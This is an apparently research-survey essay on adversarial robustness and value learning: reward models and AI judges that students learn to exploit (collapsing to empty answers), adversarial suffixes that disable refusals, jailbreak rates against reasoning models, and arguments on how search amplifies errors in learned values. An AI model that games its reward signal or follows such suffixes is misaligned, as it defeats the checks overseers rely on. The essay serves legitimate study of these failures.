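A reward model's resistance to adversarial search is a poor guide to whether it is safe to use in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a reward model for reasoning steps that withstood gradient-guided attacks but still rewarded the wrong behaviour once another model trained against it. Accuracy on a fixed test can also be a poor guide. In mathematics, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based judges were more accurate on such tests than hand-written rules but easier to exploit in training. The rules often rejected correct answers, which withholds some reward from the model but doesn't teach it to repeat a wrong answer. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so most of this evidence comes from one model family.

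Gupta and Joshi note that the original repair for empty answers was tested only outside training. Li and colleagues tested their own version during training, using a very small Qwen model as the student and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. With the unrepaired judge, five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed into producing answers that the judge wrongly accepted, while none collapsed with the repaired judge. Across these runs and a second set on school arithmetic, 88% of the answers that the unrepaired judge wrongly accepted were completely empty. The repaired judge accepted only 74 empty answers, down from 11,594, although the strings used in the repair did not cover empty answers.

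This is the best evidence that a repair can teach a judge something broader than a list of bad strings, but it still did not make the judge reliable. By a rough automatic check, 87.9% of the competition mathematics answers that the repaired judge rewarded were correct, compared with 52.5% for the unrepaired judge. The student's accuracy rose only from 15.4% to 19.0%.

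## Comparisons with people and what brittleness says about understanding

The claim that a model never understood a question if stray word fragments can disrupt its answer depends on a comparison with people. Psychologists who study infants, animals and image classifiers have found such comparisons easy to get wrong.

### The argument from brittleness

People misunderstand requests too, so errors alone are weak evidence that a model lacks understanding. But a person's misunderstanding usually has something to do with meaning, as when a listener mishears "Kenya" as "Korea" or takes an ambiguous word the wrong way. Someone who understood a question would have no reason to change their answer because a string of fragments followed it. If the string changes a model's answer, something other than the question's meaning must have controlled that answer. The same network also produces the model's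 correct answers, so they may depend on meaning no more than the wrong one did.

Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar charge against image classifiers, as Buckner (2020) recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. They compared what the classifiers had learned to a Potemkin village, which looks real only from the places people normally visit. The linguist David Lobina and others draw the sceptical conclusion about language models.

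McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, defend a more cautious version, using ordinary text instead of optimized prompts. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the rule was the same. In another test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. For 558, GPT-4 answered 1046.4, but it gave the right answer, 1036.4, when the prompt began with "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input". That sentence adds no information, but it significantly improved both models' accuracy.

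McCoy and colleagues conclude that these models work mainly with sequences of words rather than ideas, but they do not say that the models understand nothing. They recommend treating the models as a distinct kind of system with quirks left over from next-word prediction. They compare those quirks to human back pain and to the eye's blind spot, which is not evidence that people cannot see. The scores they report are out of date, and they did not analyse what instruction tuning adds.

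### Abilities that some inputs hide

The main reply to the argument separates competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and Firestone (2020) applies it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. English speakers easily follow "The dog who bit the cat barked", but many stumble over "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked" because they run out of working memory, even though they know the grammar.

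Infants provide another example. They drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when psychologists show them an object that seems to float in the air, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface. Their poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe similar obstacles in language models. Some come from how researchers ask the question. A model may give a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied", yet answer wrongly when asked which is better English. Others come from too little computation. A model may fail when it has to answer at once but succeed when it can write out its reasoning.

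A third kind of obstacle, which they call mechanistic interference, most closely resembles an adversarial suffix. In one experiment, a small network learned a general method for a type of addition, but answers it had memorized earlier kept disrupting the method until later training removed them. A suffix could likewise leave a model's processing of the question intact but trigger another process that overrides it. This explanation fits the evidence that some models still register harm in requests they comply with. But the reply supports only the claim that a model represents what the user wants, not that this representation governs its answers.

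### When the reply excuses too much

If competence means success under ideal conditions, and ideal conditions are those in which the system succeeds, then no failure can be evidence that the system lacks competence. Suppose a program stores 50 questions about African countries with their answers. It can tell a user which continent Kenya is in, but it fails if the user changes one word. Under these definitions, a defender could still say that the program understands geography and that unfamiliar wording interferes with its performance.

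The reply is testable only if its defenders can identify the obstacle without relying on the failure it is supposed to explain, and then predict what will happen when the obstacle is removed. Firestone's example is the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised Nim with a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which is good evidence that he lacked more than a suitable vocal tract.

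Some image classifiers have failed a similar test. Researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all performed at or near chance, although they could easily tell whether one shape was inside another. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still near chance after a million examples. Eyesight could not explain the gap, and neither could the answer choices, which were the same two for people and networks. Firestone accepts this as a real difference in ability, at least for networks of that design.

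The obstacle must also be separate from the ability in question, and researchers may disagree about whether it is. Language models did worse at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell interpreted this as a failure of analogical reasoning, while Webb and colleagues attributed it to the counting that the shuffled version requires. Millière and Rathkopf suggest looking inside the model to see whether the failure arises in the parts that normally produce correct answers or elsewhere.

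In the small chat models that researchers have examined, an adversarial suffix displaces the request's influence at the tokens where refusals normally form. It disables the mechanism behind ordinary refusals, so by this test the failure counts against the model's ability to refuse. If the model recognises harm elsewhere in the network, the failure does not count against that ability.

A test that removes an obstacle to a model's performance must not also teach the model the ability being tested. Many image classifiers label a cat with elephant skin an elephant because they rely on texture. After researchers retrained them on pictures in which only shape was informative, they labeled it a cat. Firestone says that the networks could have used shape but had never needed to. But the retraining changed the networks, so the result shows that they could learn to use shape, not that they already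 knew how. Similarly, if a language model ignores adversarial suffixes after adversarial training, that is little evidence of what it understood before.

### People guessing a classifier's answer

Firestone recommends giving people the same limits as machines. An image classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot describe a picture as a meaningless pattern. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, placed similar limits on 1,800 people across eight experiments. In the first, people saw 48 patterns that a classifier had confidently named as familiar objects. For each pattern, they guessed which of two labels the classifier had chosen, with the other label taken from a different pattern. They were right 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

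In most of the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance, rather than the average rate of agreement. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 2020) calculated that average from the same data.

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
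| Pattern, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Pattern, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static, choice of eight | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Photograph with a small altered patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered three-dimensional object, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

When people chose from 48 labels, anyone who matched the machine's label on two of 48 patterns counted as above chance. By the same method, about 45% of people would have counted as above chance while blindfolded. None of the 335 people who took either version of this test matched the machine's labels on half of the patterns.

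Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using crude cues to rule out labels. The classifier had labeled one pattern, a fluorescent orange curve, a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy guess when the alternatives are random, so the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also suit an orange curve. Over ten such patterns, people's agreement with the classifier fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. The classifier had been more than 99% confident when choosing among all 1,000 of its labels.

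They also tested patterns that at least nine of ten classifiers labelled the same way. When the alternative labels were well chosen, people chose the classifiers' label slightly less often than chance. So people mostly don't use the patterns that these classifiers share. Zhou and Firestone's result still holds in a weaker form, since some nonsense images contain visible hints of the object in the classifier's label.

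Zhou and Firestone add that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, and that a classifier has no way to express the difference. This limit does much less to explain why a chat model follows the fragments after a question, because the model can ignore them or say that it cannot make sense of them.

### Small changes that alter what people see

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested changes that look like faint noise, unlike the plainly strange patterns in the earlier experiments. People saw two altered versions of one photograph, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like some other object. In one experiment with 389 people, the researchers had altered one version to make classifiers see a sheep, for example, and the other to make them see a chair.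 People chose the version that the classifiers favoured about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The effect is reliable but tiny compared with the effect on the classifiers, and it appeared when people had to choose between two wrong answers.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects. They searched for small changes to photographs that would alter the answers of adversarially trained classifiers. They then showed 119 people the altered photographs, each for a fifth of a second, and asked which of nine kinds of animal they saw. The changes measured at most 30 on a scale where two unrelated photographs typically differ by 130. Random changes of that size did not affect what people saw, and changes optimized against an ordinary classifier barely did.

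Changes optimized against an adversarially trained classifier led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real picture of that animal, within the same limit, had no effect. Longer viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

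The online essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suggests that neural networks may seem brittle in a way that people are not because nobody had known which small changes to try on people. The experiment undermines the belief that human vision is stable under every small change, but it is less clear that the people made a mistake. The altered pictures contain visible features of the new animal, so someone who sees a dog turned into a cat may be describing the picture correctly. Adding an adversarial suffix to a question about Kenya does not change the question's content in a comparable way.

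### Patterns that people cannot perceive

When a network uses a pattern that people ignore, the people may be the ones making the mistake. Buckner develops this idea from Ilyas and colleagues' finding that non-robust features help classifiers label ordinary photographs. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to us may have striking contrasts for them. A scientist who dismissed these real contrasts because people can't see them would misunderstand the birds' courtship. Networks that predict how proteins fold may likewise use real patterns that are too complex for people to grasp.

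Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald found so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", yet we expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that had been useful to our ancestors. That is a reason to trust the patterns we notice, but it doesn't show that the ones we miss are useless.

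A predictive pattern can still be an artefact, which Buckner distinguishes from both real signal and random noise. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, can be used to work out where the light was, but the lens helped to create it. Buckner used to get a migraine aura whenever he cycled through a certain sunlit forest, so the aura predicted the forest perfectly without being a feature of it.

He proposes three ways to tell the difference. Researchers can trace how a network's design produces a pattern, check whether very different methods find the same pattern, and test whether changing it changes anything else. In the migraine example, medicine would not have changed the forest. Li, Wang and colleagues found that non-robust features were much less useful outside supervised learning. This is a check of the second kind, and it suggests that many of these features are partly artefacts.

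Even then, a network's reliance on a pattern is a mistake only relative to some purpose. Lens flares spoil most photographs, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted them in his *Star Trek* films. Buckner says there is often no fact about what an altered photograph "really" shows. A request is different, because the person who wrote it wanted something in particular. If someone asks which continent Kenya is in, "Nairobi" is wrong even if the string that produced it activated a real statistical pattern.

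When an adversarial suffix gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, that is a safety failure, but it is poor evidence that the model misunderstood the user. The person who added the suffix wanted the harmful answer, so the model did what its user intended and went against its developers. A suffix that made the model answer a harmless question wrongly would be better evidence of misunderstanding.

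### What a fair test with text would need

Nobody can run a gradient search on a human reader, so human robustness to optimized text is untested. Gaziv and colleagues had the same problem with vision and solved it by using a classifier whose errors carried over to people. A similar experiment with text would need prompts optimized on a language model to influence human readers too.

Existing comparisons show people text that a search has optimized against a model. The crowd workers who sorted news stories with altered letters, for example, lost little accuracy. Such comparisons test whether an attack transfers from the model to people, and triggers often fail to transfer between language models too. It would be fairer to compare the crowd workers with a second model that was not used in the search. The search can also try thousands of strings on a model that remembers none of the earlier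 attempts, whereas a person would soon become suspicious.

In one respect, though, text makes the comparison with people more informative. Zhou and Firestone point out that people may resist the faintest changes to a photograph only because they cannot see them. Readers can see an adversarial suffix, so the limits of eyesight cannot explain why they ignore it.

Researchers could compare models and people more fairly by searching for triggers using only their answers, without gradients, and allowing the same number of attempts on each. The people would not have seen the earlier strings, and would read each word once and answer immediately. If the search found fragments that reliably made people say "Nairobi" when asked for Kenya's continent, then it would be possible to understand a question and still answer it wrongly because of irrelevant text. If the search succeeded only on models, they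 would be more brittle than people under matched conditions, but researchers would still have to look inside the models to learn whether they had misrepresented the question.

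## What the findings imply for teaching AI systems human values

An AI system that learns human values from data will learn them imperfectly. Searches for optimized prompts show that errors can be easy to find even when they are too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. How much this matters depends on who is searching. An outsider can look for inputs that make a finished model misbehave. A model in training can find answers that its scoring system wrongly rewards. An agent, an AI system that makes plans and carries them out, could find plans that its own learned values rate too highly.

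### Who does the searching

Most experiments on adversarial triggers have an outsider attack the model, which shows that people can misuse it. But the model does not look for triggers, so these experiments provide little evidence of how it behaves when nobody is attacking it.

The results on reward models and AI judges are more relevant to training, because training makes any answer that earns a higher score more likely. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, treats errors in such systems as the more serious problem. Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on helper systems to train or check it, and if a helper has exploitable errors, the main system can learn the wrong behavior. The essay subjectively rates this risk for several approaches.

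| How developers align the main system | Its ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Human oversight with AI assistance | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitating a model that consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Using tools that only inspect the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

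The main system has a strong incentive to exploit the helper's errors when training directly rewards it for outputs the helper rates highly. Imitation is safer because the system only has to match its examples, but imitation cannot take a system much beyond human ability. An inspection tool provides no reward, but if developers abandon training runs that the tool flags, they will tend to keep the systems whose problems it misses.

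The FAR.AI essay expresses less concern about a main system that has good values but that outsiders can exploit, especially if the system can repair itself. How much the weakness matters depends on what the system can do for the person exploiting it. A chatbot that fails to refuse gives a bad answer, while an agent with access to bank accounts can spend the money.

The worry about agents that use their learned values to choose plans comes from a general argument about search. None of the trigger experiments involved such an agent.

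### How a search turns rare errors into likely choices

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack M. Davis argues that a function that judges actions correctly almost every time on natural inputs may still be unsafe for guiding a huge search through unnatural ones.

Suppose an agent's value function is wrong about one plan in a million. If the agent considers a billion plans, it will misjudge about 1,000 of them. Underrating a plan does little harm because the agent has plenty of others, but overrating one is dangerous because the agent chooses the plan with the highest rating.

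The effect is easy to calculate with some invented numbers. Suppose plans are worth between 0 and 100 points, with every value equally likely, and the agent rates nearly all of them exactly right. A wrong rating can fall anywhere from 0 to 200, whatever the plan is worth. Half of the wrong ratings will then exceed 100, which no correct rating can do. With an error rate e and n plans, the chance that a wrong rating above 100 comes out on top is:

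1 − (1 − e/2)ⁿ

| Plans considered | Expected errors | Chance of choosing a wrongly rated plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.05% | 99.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 4.9% | 97.6 |
| 1 million | 1 | 39% | 80.3 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | almost 100% | 50 |

The largest search does no better than picking a plan at random, because the winning plan's rating is unrelated to its true value.

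This result depends on how large the errors are. If wrong ratings fell between 0 and 100, as correct ones do, the top-rated plan would be wrongly rated only one time in a million, no matter how many plans the agent considered. The argument therefore holds only if errors can lift a bad plan above the best good ones. At least one reward model made errors this large, scoring optimized gibberish far above GPT-5's answers.

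The calculation also assumes that the agent meets errors at the rate measured in testing. A search that follows gradients, as GCG does, can find them much faster, while an agent that considers only familiar kinds of plan might meet fewer. Even an excellent test result may not help much. Davis describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million new points. But the boundary it had learned was a stretched sphere that cut through the two real ones in most of its main directions, so the network would still misclassify some points on those spheres.

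Another assumption is that nothing else checks the chosen plan. If a second value function also makes one error in a million, and its errors are unrelated to the first's, the expected number of plans that both get wrong is 0.001, compared with 1,000 for one value function alone. But triggers transfer between models, which is a reason to doubt that the errors would be unrelated, particularly when one model has learned from another's answers.

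Finally, the agent could choose at random from the best-rated 1% of the billion plans instead of taking the top-rated one. Only about 500 of those 10 million plans are errors, so the chance of choosing an error is about one in 20,000, and the average plan is worth 99.5 points. This mild limit on the search removes nearly all of the danger while giving up little value. But it works because good plans are common in the example. If only one plan in a billion would do what the designers need, a random choice from the top 1% would almost certainly miss it.

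The Go program KataGo is a real case of search guided by a learned evaluation, since it chooses moves by looking ahead and rating the resulting positions with a neural network. The FAR.AI essay describes an opponent that researchers trained to exploit KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack could still work when KataGo ran 10 million steps of search.

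KataGo's evaluation of positions therefore contained serious errors, but searching with it had not ruined the program's ordinary play. One likely reason is that Go has fixed rules, so the program can look further ahead and check its evaluation against the positions that would actually follow. An agent planning in the outside world can look ahead only with an imperfect model of that world.

### Whether better training can remove the errors

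The argument would be much weaker if training could remove the errors that a search would find. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two early AI alignment researchers, disagreed about whether it could in a 2018 exchange that Davis quotes.

Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, to leave "weird squiggles" in what the networks learned. He meant inputs that look typical of the training data but get a response that the people who labelled the data never intended. He did not expect any competitive method to be free of squiggles by the time people were building AI with general human abilities, at least if a powerful intelligence was looking for them. He thought more computing power alone would not remove them. He also worried that an optimizer strong enough to reproduce human judgement exactly might no longer be a neutral tool.

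Christiano thought the problem was probably scale. Classifying every slightly altered picture correctly should take a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. He guessed that adversarial training would work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Christiano's and Yudkowsky's predictions overlap less than they seem to. Christiano's was about small changes to natural images, while Yudkowsky's was about anything that a powerful intelligence could find. Christiano could be right about an image classifier that still has the kind of squiggles that worried Yudkowsky.

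Davis thought the evidence by 2024 somewhat supported Christiano's view. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had used adversarial training on a classifier of handwritten digits. To fool it, an attack had to make changes that were meaningful to people, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make it look like a 7 or a 4. Madry and colleagues warned that other kinds of attack might still succeed. Adversarial training also generally needed larger networks, as Christiano had expected. Davis was also impressed that attacks on robust classifiers altered photographs so that people saw different animals in them. He said he was not an expert, but concluded that better and perhaps more expensive methods might remove the squiggles after all.

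A year earlier, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* had been more pessimistic. The best available method could guarantee correct labels for 77.8% of photographs against a tiny change, and for 54.6% against a change three times as large but still invisible. The best ordinary classifier was 91.0% accurate on unaltered photographs. The essay counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Even by that limited standard, it put the chance of solving the problem before AI transforms society at only 20%, with a 45% chance of solving it afterwards and a 35% chance of never solving it.

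Results on language models partly support each side. Adversarial training protected models against new suffixes, but not reliably against similar strings at the start of the text.

That pattern fits an objection that Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, made in reply to Davis. Image classifiers give more weight to fine detail than people do, and they answer confidently even when the detail and the overall shape conflict. Dai suspects that adversarial training only teaches them to discount certain details, without fixing the underlying cause. Another commenter replied that larger models were already closing the gap. When shape and texture conflicted, a vision model with 22 billion parameters went by shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Dai doubted that scale alone had produced this improvement, and pointed out that it came a decade or more after the problem was first noticed.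 A similar delay would be too late if the first very powerful systems had already learned the wrong values.

Dai's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that adversarial training needs a limit on what the attacker may change and a correct label for each altered input. Both are available for photographs, because a cat with a few slightly altered pixels is still a cat. But a tiny change can make a good plan terrible, such as adding peanuts to a menu for someone with an allergy, so an altered plan can't simply keep the original's label. A powerful agent could also propose almost any situation, which leaves no natural limit on the changes to train against. Developers could ask people to rate each case, but that is slow and expensive, and adversarial inputs may fool people too.

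### Whether safe systems need adversarially robust values

Some alignment researchers argue that an agent's values don't have to withstand a search for their errors, because only an agent trying to get a high rating has a reason to look for flaws in the rating.

Suppose two AI assistants plan meals for a family. The first searches for menus that its model of the family would rate highly. If that model overrates dishes with French names, the assistant will fill the menu with them. The second aims for the family to eat well, and it uses what it has learned about food to decide which recipes to consider. It may also overrate dishes with French names, but it has no reason to seek them out. If it can reason about its own planning, it even has a reason to avoid them, because a menu that only exploits errors in its judgement won't feed the family any better. People seem to work more like the second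 assistant. Someone who values learning doesn't search through every possible thought for the one that gives the strongest feeling of having learned something.

On this view, an agent's values only have to be right about the plans it is likely to consider. The agent in the numerical example went wrong because it rated a billion plans indiscriminately and chose the one it rated highest, which is a poor way to plan even when it is possible.

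Critics reply that a capable agent must still select strongly among possible plans, and that its learned values guide the selection. New circumstances after training may expose errors that the agent never learned to avoid. The second assistant can avoid a misleading menu only if it recognizes it as misleading, and the worst errors are those where a bad plan looks good to it. Some expect agents that search harder to outcompete more restrained ones economically, though others answer that an exhaustive search mostly wastes effort.

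Both sides accept that learned values contain errors, but they disagree about whether an agent's own planning would push it towards those errors. Trigger experiments cannot settle this, because in them an outsider does the pushing. Experiments with reward models come closer, and they reveal a problem for the hopeful view that planning would not have this effect. Even an assistant that would never try to exploit errors in its own values must first learn those values, and training on a faulty reward model can teach it to value French names.

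Defenders of preference training respond that a reward model can have many flaws as long as people keep comparing new answers during training. When the language model starts to exploit a flaw, people mark down the bad answers and the reward model learns from the correction. On this view, poor robustness means that developers need more human comparisons, but the method can still work. The FAR.AI essay agrees that such corrections help, but warns that the main system might exploit flaws faster than people can fix them, or learn to trick people as well. It therefore favours alignment methods that tolerate flaws in helper systems, such as reward models, over trying to make those systems flawless.

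### Training models to weigh conflicting norms

Learned values can also fail on readable requests. Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that this happens because preference training gives a model separate habits without teaching it to weigh one norm against another.

Developers commonly want models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a speech an hour before giving it. Honesty favours listing every weakness, but it would be more helpful to mention only the two that the speaker still has time to fix. Millière draws on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that each duty gives us a reason to act, but a stronger duty can outweigh it. We should normally keep a promise, for example, but not if keeping it means failing to prevent a serious accident.

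According to Millière, a model with ordinary preference training doesn't do this weighing, but follows whichever habit the wording of the request activates most strongly. It might list every weakness in the speech because the user wrote "honest", and do the same if the speech were a month away. A person would consider how much time was left. Developers can train the model to handle each new failure, but Millière expects this to protect it only against similar requests.

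People also fall for manipulation that sets one duty against another, such as when a caller pretends to be a colleague in a hurry and talks an employee into revealing a password. Millière says people resist such tricks much better than models because they can stop and think, and that they fail mainly when rushed, stressed or distracted. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on separate studies of human psychology and fraud, not on a direct comparison between people and models.

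Nonsense suffixes play only a small part in Millière's argument, since he thinks a separate classifier can easily detect them, but findings about models' internals are relevant to it. A refusal that depends on a few tokens at the start of the reply looks more like a habit than a considered judgement. However, the separate harmfulness direction suggests that models already have some of the information they would need to weigh a request properly. Millière notes that models can recognise an implausible story when asked about it directly, and infers that they understand the situation but cannot weigh the norms. They might instead be able to weigh the norms but fail to do so when the prompt does not call for it.

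Reasoning models offer a natural test because their chains of thought look like deliberation. Millière reports mixed results from early 2025. OpenAI's o1 resisted a standard set of jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, but 28% of the most effective ones still worked. On a public platform where people compete to break models, attacks on o1 succeeded slightly more often than attacks on GPT-4o. DeepSeek's R1 sometimes raised a safety concern in its reasoning and then complied anyway. Millière concludes that, besides producing sensible reasoning, a model must notice a conflict between norms, judge how much each norm matters in the case at hand, settle the conflict on principle, and act on its conclusion.

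Later work shows that training can make models act more reliably on their conclusions. Models that learned to state a decision before replying acted on it, and their replies became safer, but they also refused more harmless questions. A model that had only become more cautious would show the same pattern, whereas one that weighs norms better should give safer replies and refuse fewer harmless questions.

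OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" did improve both in o1, according to Millière. The company first trained the model to refer to written safety policies in its reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with an AI judge that had access to the policies. Millière takes the improvement as support for his diagnosis, though he notes that o1 remained vulnerable. The improvement also limits the diagnosis, because the method still consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the same tools can produce better weighing when developers reward different things, then training on rewards does not inevitably produce shallow habits. However, the method depends on an AI judge, which may have exploitable errors of its own.

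These tests cover only early reasoning models. They cannot show how well the models of late 2026 weigh conflicting norms.

### Knowing human values and acting on them

If models already know a lot about what people value, value learning may be going better than its early theorists expected. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) defends a version of this claim against researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, who have long argued that alignment is extremely difficult.

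Barnett distinguishes between an AI system understanding human values, giving people a usable way to find out how good an outcome is (which he calls value identification), and caring about human values, in the sense of acting to promote them. A system could understand human values without providing value identification, because it could lie or stay silent.

GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett took this as evidence that value identification is easier than MIRI had suggested. He thought GPT-4 was on the way to identifying human values about as reliably as an ordinary person does.

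As Barnett summarises it, the reply is that MIRI always expected a powerful AI to understand human values and thought the hard part was making it care about them, so GPT-4's good answers are no evidence that it cares. Barnett agrees that he has not shown that GPT-4 cares, but he argues that MIRI had expected both problems to be hard. He cites a 2016 paper in which MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task". In a talk the following year, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. He blamed the flood partly on an instruction that left out other things Mickey cared about.

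A year after the essay appeared, Barnett restated its main point. People around 2015 had worried that AI systems would pursue badly specified goals too literally, but language models normally act on what the user intends. This is a claim about behaviour, so it isn't enough to reply that the models merely know what people want. On ordinary requests, a good chat model does largely follow the user's intention.

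Adversarial triggers weaken Barnett's proposal that developers could ask a future model whether an outcome is good and treat its answers as an adequate human value function. This may work for outcomes that arise in the normal course of events, but if another system searches for outcomes the model will rate highly, the model must also judge unusual cases correctly. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better moral judgement than people have, but reward models and AI judges have made mistakes an ordinary person would not make, such as preferring gibberish to a good answer or accepting an empty answer as correct.

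Triggers also give some support to the reply that a model can know what is harmful without caring about it, because a model can comply with a request while its activations at the words of the request still contain information about harm. But when a suffix causes this, an outsider had to search for that suffix. Some chat models provide better evidence, since they accepted plainly worded harmful requests without any trigger while still representing those requests as harmful. Even this does not show that the models were pursuing some other goal, because a weak connection between recognising harm and refusing would produce the same mistakes.
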